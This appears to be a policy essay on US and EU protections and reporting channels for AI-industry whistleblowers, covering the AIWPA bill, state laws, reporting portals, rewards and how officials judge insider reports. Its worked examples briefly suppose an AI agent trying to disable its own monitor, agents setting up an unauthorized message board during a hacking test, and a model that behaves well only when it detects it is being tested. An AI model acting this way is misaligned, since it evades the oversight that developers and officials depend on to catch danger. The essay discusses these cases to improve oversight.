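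Murray's case also shows how slow these disputes can be. In February 2025, thirteen years after he lost his job, the appeals court overturned the jury's verdict in his favor for a second time. It held that the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely by telling jurors it could be something that merely tended to affect the decision to fire him.

The AIWPA expressly applies the airline law's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department, but unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it has no matching sentence for cases in court. A company could therefore argue that a jury should use a test that is harder for the employee to meet. A judge would probably reject this argument, because the lawsuit arises from the same complaint, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the missing sentence.

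### Getting to court, and what she could win

If the Labor Department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of the engineer filing her complaint, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

A dismissed whistleblower would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could sue, apparently within 90 days of her dismissal. This makes the bill's six-year time limit for lawsuits, which Gitau and colleagues count among its strengths, less generous than it looks. An engineer who spent four months negotiating a severance deal could lose her federal claim before she had spoken to a lawyer.

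The right to a jury trial matters a lot to supporters. An article in the National Law Review argued that any AI whistleblower law should copy the Taxpayer First Act, a 2019 law whose protections for people who report tax violations include a right to a jury trial in federal court. A jury may be more sympathetic than an official to a dismissed engineer, and a public trial could reveal what she had tried to report.

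An employee who wins would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she uses them. This would remove one of Dodd-Frank's main weaknesses for AI staff and prevent a company from using exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones to buy out a former employee's right to report.

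### Repairing the bill

Gitau and his coauthors are from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with changes. Three of the gaps they identify affect people officials would particularly want to hear from.

The bill leaves out many outside evaluators. A METR researcher may discover that a developer has misreported its test results, but she works for METR, which often receives no payment from the developer. She would have a claim against METR if it fired her for telling Congress, but nobody would have a claim if the developer responded by ending METR's access.

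Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person or organization with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement, and letting them sue the developer. This would help, but the bill's remedies suit employees. An unpaid evaluator has no lost wages to double, and a judge may be reluctant to make a company restore an outsider's access. Companies might also sign fewer access agreements. The change would work better alongside another of the group's proposals, a penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the penalty could reach $50 million, enough to make it reconsider cutting off an evaluator.

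The AIWPA would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who makes a protected disclosure, but an engineer who doesn't know this may still obey the agreement. To address this gap, Gitau and colleagues propose a rule like the SEC's that would ban agreements that discourage protected reports, even if the company never tries to enforce them.

For the ban to be enforced, Congress would have to give the Labor Department the power and staff to look for illegal agreements. Under the AIWPA, cases begin when a worker complains, and a worker silenced by a contract is unlikely to complain about it. The SEC's rule works because the SEC can read a company's contracts and fine the company without waiting for a victim to complain. A cheaper measure would be to require every confidentiality agreement to list, on its first page, the officials employees may always contact.

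The third gap is equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that a court might refuse to compensate an employee for lost shares in a private company because their value is too speculative. It suggests adding a sentence that would make taking back equity unlawful retaliation.

A remedy that doubles an engineer's lost salary but leaves out her equity would cover less of her total loss the more her shares have grown. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If exactly half is equity, doubling the salary would replace all the lost pay, so their claim that the remedy would cover only 20–30% of the loss doesn't follow from these figures. But if her shares had grown tenfold since the company granted them, doubling her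 salary would cover only about 18%.

Sayidali's sentence would protect shares an employee already owns, like Kokotajlo's. A judge would still have to put a price on shares that would have vested later. The law could avoid this by letting the judge order the company to hand over the shares themselves.

Some of the smaller proposed changes look less useful. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California's does. This would help the engineer in the example, but a three-week gap is already good evidence that the report and the punishment are connected, and a company could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91.

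They also want courts to be able to protect an employee's job while her case continues. The airline law already lets the Labor Department order early reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe her, but enforcing these orders has been a problem. In 2006 a divided federal appeals court refused to enforce one under Sarbanes-Oxley. Giving judges clear power to protect her job during the case would fix this, and would help her more than a larger payment years later.

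Foreign staff have a more urgent problem because a worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She could have to leave months before she could sue. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Department of Homeland Security permit her to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continues. This would work only if the department acted within those 60 days, and adding immigration to a bipartisan bill could lose it votes.

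### Objections to a new kind of claim

No leading AI company appears to have publicly opposed the bill. More than 20 public interest groups endorsed it in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a briefing for employers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that he saw no great downside to the bill, and that the strongest criticism of it would be that it doesn't go far enough.

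The strongest objection to the bill is that it is much broader than its title suggests. It covers any federal violation committed during the use of AI, by almost any employer. If a shop cheats its cashiers out of overtime using scheduling software that learns from data, a cashier who reports this could be protected. The bill excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but as more businesses use AI, it could become a general whistleblower law that Congress never debated. Limiting the part about federal violations to AI developers and their contractors would answer this objection without weakening protection for staff at frontier AI developers.

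Employers may also worry that an engineer who expects to be fired for poor work will send a senator a warning first. The company would then have to meet the heavier burden of proof. But the engineer would still need a reasonable belief in a specific danger, and a company that had recorded the poor work before the warning would have a good defense.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that weak claims don't automatically succeed. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law. But not all of the dismissed cases seem to have been weak. The department rejected many because the employee worked for a subsidiary, and Congress later changed the law to cover subsidiaries. Vague or narrow wording in a law can defeat good claims too.

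Another objection is that Congress should understand AI better before it legislates. Senator Rand Paul made this argument in September 2026 against a bill to require emergency "kill switches", and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The argument is weaker against whistleblower protection, because the AIWPA wouldn't require anyone to redesign a product and Congress could learn about AI from staff who are allowed to talk to it.

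### How the other bills would affect state law

The AIWPA has no clause that overrides state law, so an engineer could normally still use California's or New York's protections. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly preserves workers' other rights, and Congress could copy that provision into the AIWPA to prevent disputes over whether state protections still apply.

Some of the broader AI bills would override state laws. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would require audits twice a year and fine companies up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft included whistleblower protections, but they considered the AIWPA stronger.

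The draft was then split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the rules for the most capable models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Developers' duties under the Act would include publishing information about their models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to outside review. Saxena mentions no protection for staff who report that a developer has broken these rules.

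The draft also contained the three-year block on state laws about building AI models, which Congress could renew. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. For a whistleblower in California, the effects would be mixed:

- Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every industry. It would also protect reports that a company had broken the new federal rules.
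- SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic but legal dangers might disappear, because it applies only to frontier developers. So might the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires.
- If the state rules disappeared before the federal ones took effect, a company could break its own safety framework in the meantime without violating either.

If Congress passed these limits without the AIWPA, an engineer on a California safety team could lose her main protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and no federal protection would replace it. Workers in New York and Illinois could still rely on their states' general whistleblower laws.

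Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive that version, particularly if Congress stated that a federal law without such rules doesn't count as stricter.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge the laws they considered onerous and to consider withholding some federal money from the states that passed them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, but a successful lawsuit could stop California from enforcing that law.

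Anthropic has reportedly drafted a bill as well. The text doesn't appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether the bill would protect whistleblowers or override state law.

### What could still pass

Grassley tried to pass the AIWPA in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure passes a bill quickly unless a senator objects, as Paul did to the kill-switch bill on 16 September. Public reports don't seem to identify who objected to the AIWPA, which was still pending in November.

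Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also tried to attach the protections to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, among more than 230 that senators submitted on 24 June. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which means only that senators could take it up later. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections nearly identical to the AIWPA's and praise it for adding contractors, but the AIWPA already covers contractors.

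A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a narrower measure for the same defense bill. It would create a program for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department and protect people who make disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The proposal was vague, and it seems unlikely to help an engineer whose company's model has nothing to do with the military.

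As of 1 December, Congress had not settled the final defense bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe a push to add limits on selling AI chips to China. There is no public sign that negotiators have accepted the whistleblower amendment.

| Proposal | Protection for AI whistleblowers | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWPA | Yes | None intended | In committee in both chambers |
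| Grassley-Coons amendment | Yes, nearly identical | Probably none | Not known to be in the final defense bill |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, but weaker | Three-year block on laws about building models | Split into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act | None reported | Would replace state frontier safety laws | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| Pentagon incident program | Some, with few details | Probably none | Not known to be in the final defense bill |

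Every bill that hasn't become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. Any protections in the final defense bill would become law if Trump signed it.

The AIWPA may have a better chance in the next Congress. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so if they all supported the bill, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Two Republicans, Grassley and Josh Hawley, already sponsor it. Supporters would still have to win over two more, get the bill through the House, and persuade Trump to sign it.

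## The office that receives reports

A law against retaliation does little for an engineer who has no suitable office to report to. She needs one that can receive her report without exposing her, understand it, act on it and tell her the outcome. The AIWPA lists officials she could approach, from the Attorney General to any member of Congress, but it wouldn't require any of them to set up a secure inbox or hire people who understand AI.

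*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), quotes an anonymous insider at a frontier company who wanted a channel where staff could feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". A few offices now offer something close to that.

### One report, from upload to reply

Suppose in February 2027 an engineer in New York discovers that her company switched off the monitor on its AI agents for nine days. The company says in its published safety framework that the monitor always runs, so switching it off probably broke the RAISE Act. She decides to tell the state's attorney general.

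The attorney general's office opened an online whistleblower portal in 2019. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2019), a law firm, users had to download Tor, software that hides where an internet connection comes from, and received a unique code after filing. With a code like that, the engineer can log in later and answer the office's questions without giving her name. But Tor won't hide her if she files from a work laptop that records her screen. If she loses the code or never logs in again, the office won't get its answers.

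What she writes may also reveal who she is. When the portal opened, Urban warned in *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower Portal* that people close to the wrongdoing could often identify a source from the information alone. If the engineer uploads the monitor's log, the company may have a record of who downloaded it. A short typed summary is safer for her, though harder for officials to check.

The office also needs people who can understand the report. Its first reader may be a lawyer who works mostly on data breaches and online scams. The lawyer might ask whose data the agents stole and close the file on learning that they stole none. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that any agency taking AI reports have technical experts or ready access to them. An expert doesn't have to read every report first, but the lawyer has to know when to call one.

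Even a careful office can expose its source once it starts to investigate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that an SEC lawyer did this by accident while questioning an executive of Pipeline Trading Systems, a stock-trading firm. The lawyer took out a notebook that the whistleblower had handed over, and the executive recognized the handwriting. The New York office should therefore demand a year of the monitor's logs, not just those nine days.

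Finally, the office has to write back. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nobody will act. Investigators often can't say much without harming their case, but they can confirm that they have read the report, say whether the matter falls within their powers, and tell the sender when they close the case. An engineer who hears nothing for six months may go to a newspaper instead, and the law may not protect her if she does.

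### Where an AI insider can report now

| Receiving body | Who may report | Anonymity | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Anyone with a professional link to a provider, in any country | Yes, with a two-way inbox | Demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| New York attorney general | Anyone with inside knowledge | Yes, through the portal | Subpoena records and sue |
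| California attorney general | Anyone, though SB 53 protects only some staff who report lawful dangers | The law promises confidentiality during the first review | Subpoena records and sue |
| Congressional offices | Anyone | Depends on the office | Committees can subpoena witnesses and hold hearings, but can't fine anyone |

The European AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. A source can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission invites reports from current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members, according to guidance quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

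*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) also lists the deadlines the AI Office has set itself. The office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it reports back on what it has done.

AIWI found that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the source's consent before sharing identifying details with a third party. AIWI praised these rules, but it isn't a neutral judge because it advised the AI Office on them. It also admitted that it couldn't verify how the rules work in practice and that the office had yet to prove it could enforce the law. The office doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received or what became of them.

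The Commission also runs a similar form for complaints from the general public, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires people to give their names and contact details. An engineer who uses it by mistake loses her anonymity. Americans can use the whistleblower tool, but the 2016 immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports to American officials, not European ones. An engineer in San Francisco could tell the AI Office that her company skipped a test, but she should see a lawyer before she sends anything about how the model works.

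New York has made the most direct appeal to AI workers. On 17 September 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking them to report dangerous or illegal conduct through her portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that the alert named no company or investigation. James can already act on poor data security under the state's SHIELD Act and on hacking under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. From January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act.

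In November, James created a unit to lead this work and lend technical expertise to the rest of her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit could fix the problem of the lawyer who closes the file, but only once it has staff, and it will need engineers as well as attorneys. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that it was still looking for attorneys in late November.

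In November 2025, AIWI expected California's attorney general to open a channel designed for reports under SB 53. State law already required the office to run a general whistleblower hotline and to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but that requirement doesn't cover what happens afterwards. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. It also lets the attorney general pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, so a report may reach officials the employee doesn't trust.

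Staff reports go to the attorney general, but companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so officials will notice that a company left something out only if the two offices compare their reports. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the staff reports, which should at least show whether anyone uses the channel.

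Congressional offices have no common system for handling whistleblower reports. One senator may have an experienced investigator and an encrypted phone line, while another may have only an intern who opens the mail. The House has an ombuds office that trains members' staff to handle whistleblowers, but it doesn't investigate their reports. A committee can force a company to produce records, but a single member usually can't. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a company can't use that law to request a letter that an engineer sent to a congressional office.

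But nothing stops a member of Congress from naming a source. In February 2020, Senator Rand Paul read on the Senate floor the name of a man some media outlets had identified as the whistleblower behind President Trump's first impeachment. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate.

CAISI, whose testers would understand a report about an agent monitor immediately, doesn't appear to have a public portal for insiders at all.

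Portals can change how companies behave even if few people use them. After the New York alert, a law firm advised AI companies, in a briefing on Mondaq, to check that staff had meaningful ways to raise concerns internally, to train managers not to retaliate, and to keep documents that investigators might want. A company that follows this advice may fix a problem before anyone needs the portal.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

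Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what makes people come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, including the person's job, motives and treatment afterwards. Where the sources didn't settle a question for every case, they reported the result as a range or a minimum.

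| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harmed their own career | 43–57% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Bore a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organization | At least 83% |

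The move outwards suggests that many people try their employer first and turn to outsiders when that fails. A government office will therefore often hear about a problem only after the company has had a chance to fix it. About 75% of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, according to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16*. The SEC's rules encourage this. If an employee tells her company first and contacts the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the day she told the company.

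The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. They included only well-known people whose reports had some effect. Both lists probably omit people whose warnings had no effect and colleagues who saw the same thing but kept quiet. So the study can't show how likely an engineer's report is to succeed, or prove that a particular safeguard would persuade her to make it.

The retaliation figure could be too high or too low. A dramatic dismissal helps make a whistleblower famous, which would push the figure up, but people whom retaliation silenced early would never appear on the lists, which would push it down. The sample is also small, so even if it were perfectly representative, finding retaliation in 17 of 30 cases would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

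The whistleblowers' stated motives also deserve some skepticism, since almost everyone prefers to look principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though they stood to win a share of the money recovered. Motives can be mixed. At least a third of the 30 whistleblowers bore a grudge, and their reports still had an effect.

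Only four of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and outsiders later exposed two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. This is the least useful of the figures, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. Beri and Baker think psychological stress may also have led some whistleblowers to neglect their own protection.

All four had given their information to journalists or to WikiLeaks, so their cases aren't direct evidence about government portals. But two of them were exposed in ways that better software for uploading files wouldn't have prevented. Manning confided in a stranger online, who turned her in. In Winner's case, the FBI found that only six people had printed the document she leaked, and that she had emailed the news site from her work computer.

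Beri and Baker draw on the cases and earlier research to recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports, hire enough staff to read them, and publicize itself. They also want it to advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. This last idea might matter most for AI, where an evaluator can know exactly what a model did without knowing whether a law covers it.

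### What a reward would be worth

Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers, as the SEC does. If someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. In 2023, one whistleblower received nearly $279 million. A whistleblower who wants both a reward and anonymity must file through a lawyer.

Most people who report to the SEC don't receive an award. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. More than 14,000 of the tips came from two individuals. Excluding those, there was about one award for every 230 tips, though awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Critics say that a team of 30 to 50 people can't read so many tips properly. An AI office that offered rewards would probably receive a similar number,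 and anyone can now use a chatbot to write thousands of plausible tips.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If California paid rewards at the SEC's rates, which it doesn't, a whistleblower who exposed one violation with the maximum penalty would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. The engineer with a $4 million grant of shares loses $2 million if her company fires her halfway through vesting, so the largest reward would cover 15% of her loss. She would have to expose seven such violations to break even. Even the whole penalty for one violation would cover only half of her loss. Under the SEC's rules she would receive nothing for one violation, because the SEC pays rewards only when the penalty exceeds $1 million.

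The European AI Office doesn't pay rewards to whistleblowers. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $150 million, and a reward at the SEC's rates of 10% to 30% would be $15 million to $45 million.

New York City is considering a much smaller scheme. A bill before the City Council would let people file complaints about breaches of the city's AI rules and collect 25% of any money the city recovers, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Another bill in the same package sets a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. A quarter of that is $6,250, or about three working days' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer, based on self-reported figures.

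A reward set as a percentage of a penalty is worth nothing if no law forbids what the company did. A researcher who finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with biological weapons might prevent a disaster and still earn no reward, while someone who reports a missing document could get $300,000. Rewards also make early warnings less attractive, because if the company fixes a danger soon after an engineer reports it, there may never be a violation to fine. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, but that doesn't help someone who spoke up before anything illegal had happened.

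One familiar objection to rewards is that they encourage false reports. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little damage unless officials believe them. That is right about penalties, but somebody still has to read the reports. Another familiar objection is that money could weaken moral motives, so that people who would have spoken up for free start thinking about what their information is worth. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this have had conflicting results, and conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks. Their own cases don't settle the question, because only four of the 30 people used a legal route that could have paid them.

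Rewards suit some violations better than others. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to add a whistleblower program to the export-control law. Smuggling AI chips is clearly illegal, and the fine can be twice the value of the shipment. For $100 million of smuggled chips, a reward of 10–30% of the maximum fine would be $20–60 million. A securities case against an AI company that misled its investors could also bring a large reward, but this gives an engineer a reason to present a dangerous model as a problem for shareholders and report it to an agency with more expertise in securities than in AI.

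For everything else, covering the whistleblower's losses makes more sense than paying her a share of what the company pays. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, argues that people need a way to recover their losses if we want them to speak up. Lawsuits can eventually provide this, but a public fund could do it sooner by paying legal fees and part of the lost equity to anyone whose warning an official had judged reasonable, even if the company had broken no law. Developers could finance the fund through a levy. At $2 million per person, it couldn't help many people, but few would probably need it.

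### Protection instead of money

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near-misses. Few pilots trusted the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

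A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude sends NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may phone her to ask what happened. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp, removes details that could identify her, and adds the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA says the system has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

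The pilot gets no money for her report. But if the FAA later finds out about the mistake from another source, it won't fine her or suspend her license, although it can still record a violation. This protection applies only if she sent the report within ten days and the FAA hadn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

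AI needs something like this for near-misses. An engineer may see an agent try to disable its own monitor and fail. The attempt harms nobody and may break no law, but it could matter a great deal to another company running a similar agent. An office that can't punish anyone may hear about more of these events than a prosecutor would. CAISI, like NASA, isn't a regulator, but it would need more money and more independence from the White House to do this job.

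The protection would have to work differently, however. A pilot worries about the FAA, which can promise not to penalize her. An AI engineer worries mostly about her employer, and a regulator can't make that promise for the employer. The regulator could instead agree not to fine the company for an accidental breach if any employee reported it within ten days. Managers would then have less reason to resent the report, and might even be grateful for it.

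Removing names also protects pilots better than it would protect AI staff. Thousands of similar flights take off every day, so a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train the most capable models. If a public bulletin had described a thousand agents setting up an unauthorized message board during a hacking test, people in the industry might have guessed which company was involved, and the company could have guessed which team. A similar reporting system for AI would often have to share its warnings privately with other developers, or wait until several companies had reported the same kind of event.

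### Reasons to distrust the government

So far the company has been the main threat to the source. But some engineers trust their company more than they trust the government, and they have reasons from recent history.

Governments lose secrets through hacks and leaks. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department now houses CAISI. A file of unfixed weaknesses at several AI companies would be an even better target. Officials and contractors also leak. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. The five-year prison sentence he received in 2024 could not undo the disclosure.

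Officials may also favor a company. In early 2025, Elon Musk led a federal cost-cutting project while running xAI. An xAI engineer with a safety concern could reasonably have wondered who in the government would see a report. Or officials may not be interested. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

The opposite fear, that officials will use a report against the company, probably keeps more safety-minded staff quiet. In early 2026, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on military use of its models. An Anthropic engineer who discovered a minor lapse soon afterwards might have wanted officials to know about it, but not wanted to help people who were already angry with her employer to punish it. She also couldn't have chosen who would read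 her report in later years. According to Legal 500, thirteen new state attorneys general will take office in January 2027. They will inherit their predecessors' files.

No single safeguard answers all of these fears:

| Fear | Safeguard | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An official reveals the source by accident | Store names apart from reports, and ask the source before sharing anything that identifies her | Facts that only a few people knew |
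| Hackers or foreign spies read the files | Collect few technical details, and read sensitive documents at the company | The report itself, which may describe a weakness |
| An official leaks a report for political gain | Limit who can read it, log each time someone opens it, and prosecute leaks | Senior officials who have a right to read it |
| An official buries a report to help a company | Set deadlines, publish case counts, and give a second office the power to ask about it | More people who could leak it |
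| An official uses a report to punish a company | Let the company reply first, give written reasons, and allow an appeal to a court | Damage to the company before the court rules |

Some of these safeguards work against each other. Suppose each office has a 30% chance of ignoring a report and a 5% chance of leaking it. If the engineer tells two offices that act independently instead of one, the chance that her report is ignored falls from 30% to 9%, but the chance of a leak rises from 5% to almost 10%. The added risk is worth taking if the report says that a company skipped a test, but not if it explains how to get past the security on a model's weights.

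Someone making a report can get much of the benefit of reporting to two offices, without the extra risk, by sending the details to one and only a receipt to the other. The second office, perhaps an inspector general or a congressional committee, would learn the date of the report, its general subject and who received it. If nothing had happened after three months, it could ask why.

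## How officials can judge what insiders tell them

An insider can be sincere and still be wrong. She may have seen only part of the work, or hold a grudge, or most of her colleagues may know about the same results and not be worried. An official who acts on every warning will sometimes disrupt a company without good reason. He can check much of what she tells him instead of simply believing or ignoring her, and how he checks it depends on the kind of statement she makes.

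### Four kinds of statement

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company tells an official that the company's new model behaves well in safety tests only because it detects that it is being tested. She adds that it will misbehave once customers use it, and that the company should delay the release. These claims need different evidence.

| Kind of statement | Her claim | What can corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
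| Observed fact | In 60 of 200 test transcripts, the model wrote that it was probably being tested | The transcripts, and colleagues who read them |
| Technical interpretation | The model behaves well because it recognizes the tests | A new test without the clues, and experts who look for other explanations |
| Forecast | It will misbehave after release | Her reasons and her past forecasts for now, and later what happens |
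| Judgment of acceptable risk | The company should delay the release | Nothing can prove it, though officials can check the facts it rests on |

The insider's advantage over the official is greatest on the facts, because she was there. Outside experts may interpret the transcripts as well as she can. Her forecast deserves some weight, since she has used a model that outsiders haven't, but the official could test her forecasting by asking for a prediction that can be checked soon, such as whether customers will report a particular kind of misbehavior within three months. Her job gives her no more authority than any other citizen has on how much risk is acceptable, and the same is true of her chief executive. They could agree that the chance of a disaster is 2% and still disagree about whether to release the model.

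American courts draw a similar line between what a witness saw and opinions that need expertise. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, appealed against her fraud conviction partly because, she argued, former employees had improperly given expert testimony. The appeals court agreed in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025) that some of them had given opinions that required expertise, but found that this hadn't affected the verdict. According to CBS News, the court accepted the testimony of Erika Cheung, an employee who said the company's device was unreliable, because a layperson could have reached the same conclusion.

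### How much one report should count

Suppose, for illustration, that officials oversee 1,000 AI projects and 10% of them conceal a serious problem. In each project, one employee is well placed to notice. If there is a problem, she reports it 40% of the time, and if there isn't, she mistakenly reports one 5% of the time.

Officials will receive 40 correct reports from the 100 projects with a problem, and 45 mistaken ones from the 900 without one. So a report has a 47% chance (40 in 85) of being right. That is easily enough to justify asking for the logs, but probably not enough to justify stopping a release.

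A second employee who reports the same problem independently, with the same error rates, raises the chance to 88%. But if both women are repeating one internal message and didn't see the evidence themselves, they count as one source, and the chance stays at 47%.

If nobody reports anything, the chance of a concealed problem falls only from 10% to 6.6%, because most employees who see a real problem keep quiet. If better legal protection persuaded them to report real problems 90% of the time, silence would lower the chance from 10% to 1.2%. Protection makes silence informative too, which helps companies with nothing to hide because officials have a good reason to leave them alone.

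It also helps officials interpret disagreement. Suppose one employee reports a problem and an equally well-placed colleague doesn't. At the 40% reporting rate, the colleague's silence lowers the chance that the problem is real only from 47% to 36%, since she may be afraid to report it. At the 90% rate, her silence lowers the chance from 67% to 17%.

Protection could also encourage people with weak evidence to report. If the rate of mistaken reports rose from 5% to 20% while the rate of correct ones rose to 90%, a single report would have only a one-in-three chance of being right, and officials would have 270 reports to check instead of 85. When no one reported, the chance of a real problem would still be low, at 1.4%.

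Nobody knows the real rates for AI companies. Beri and Baker's 30 cases were all successful, so officials can't use them to estimate the rate of false alarms. If an office recorded whether each report it received turned out to be right, within a few years it could start to estimate the share that were.

### A warning that held up

Theranos claimed it could run accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger. Nguyen recounts that staff told Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, that its Edison device was unreliable, but that the two dismissed these concerns or blamed something else. Cheung has said that after leaving the company she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories.

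CMS inspected the laboratory without warning in late 2015. It later called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", though it didn't say who had complained. The company's own records supported the staff. According to Fortune (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal, 29% of the quality-control checks on the company's devices in October 2014 fell outside the range Theranos considered acceptable. If that range was two standard deviations, a common choice, chance would have put only about 5% of checks outside it. CMS concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

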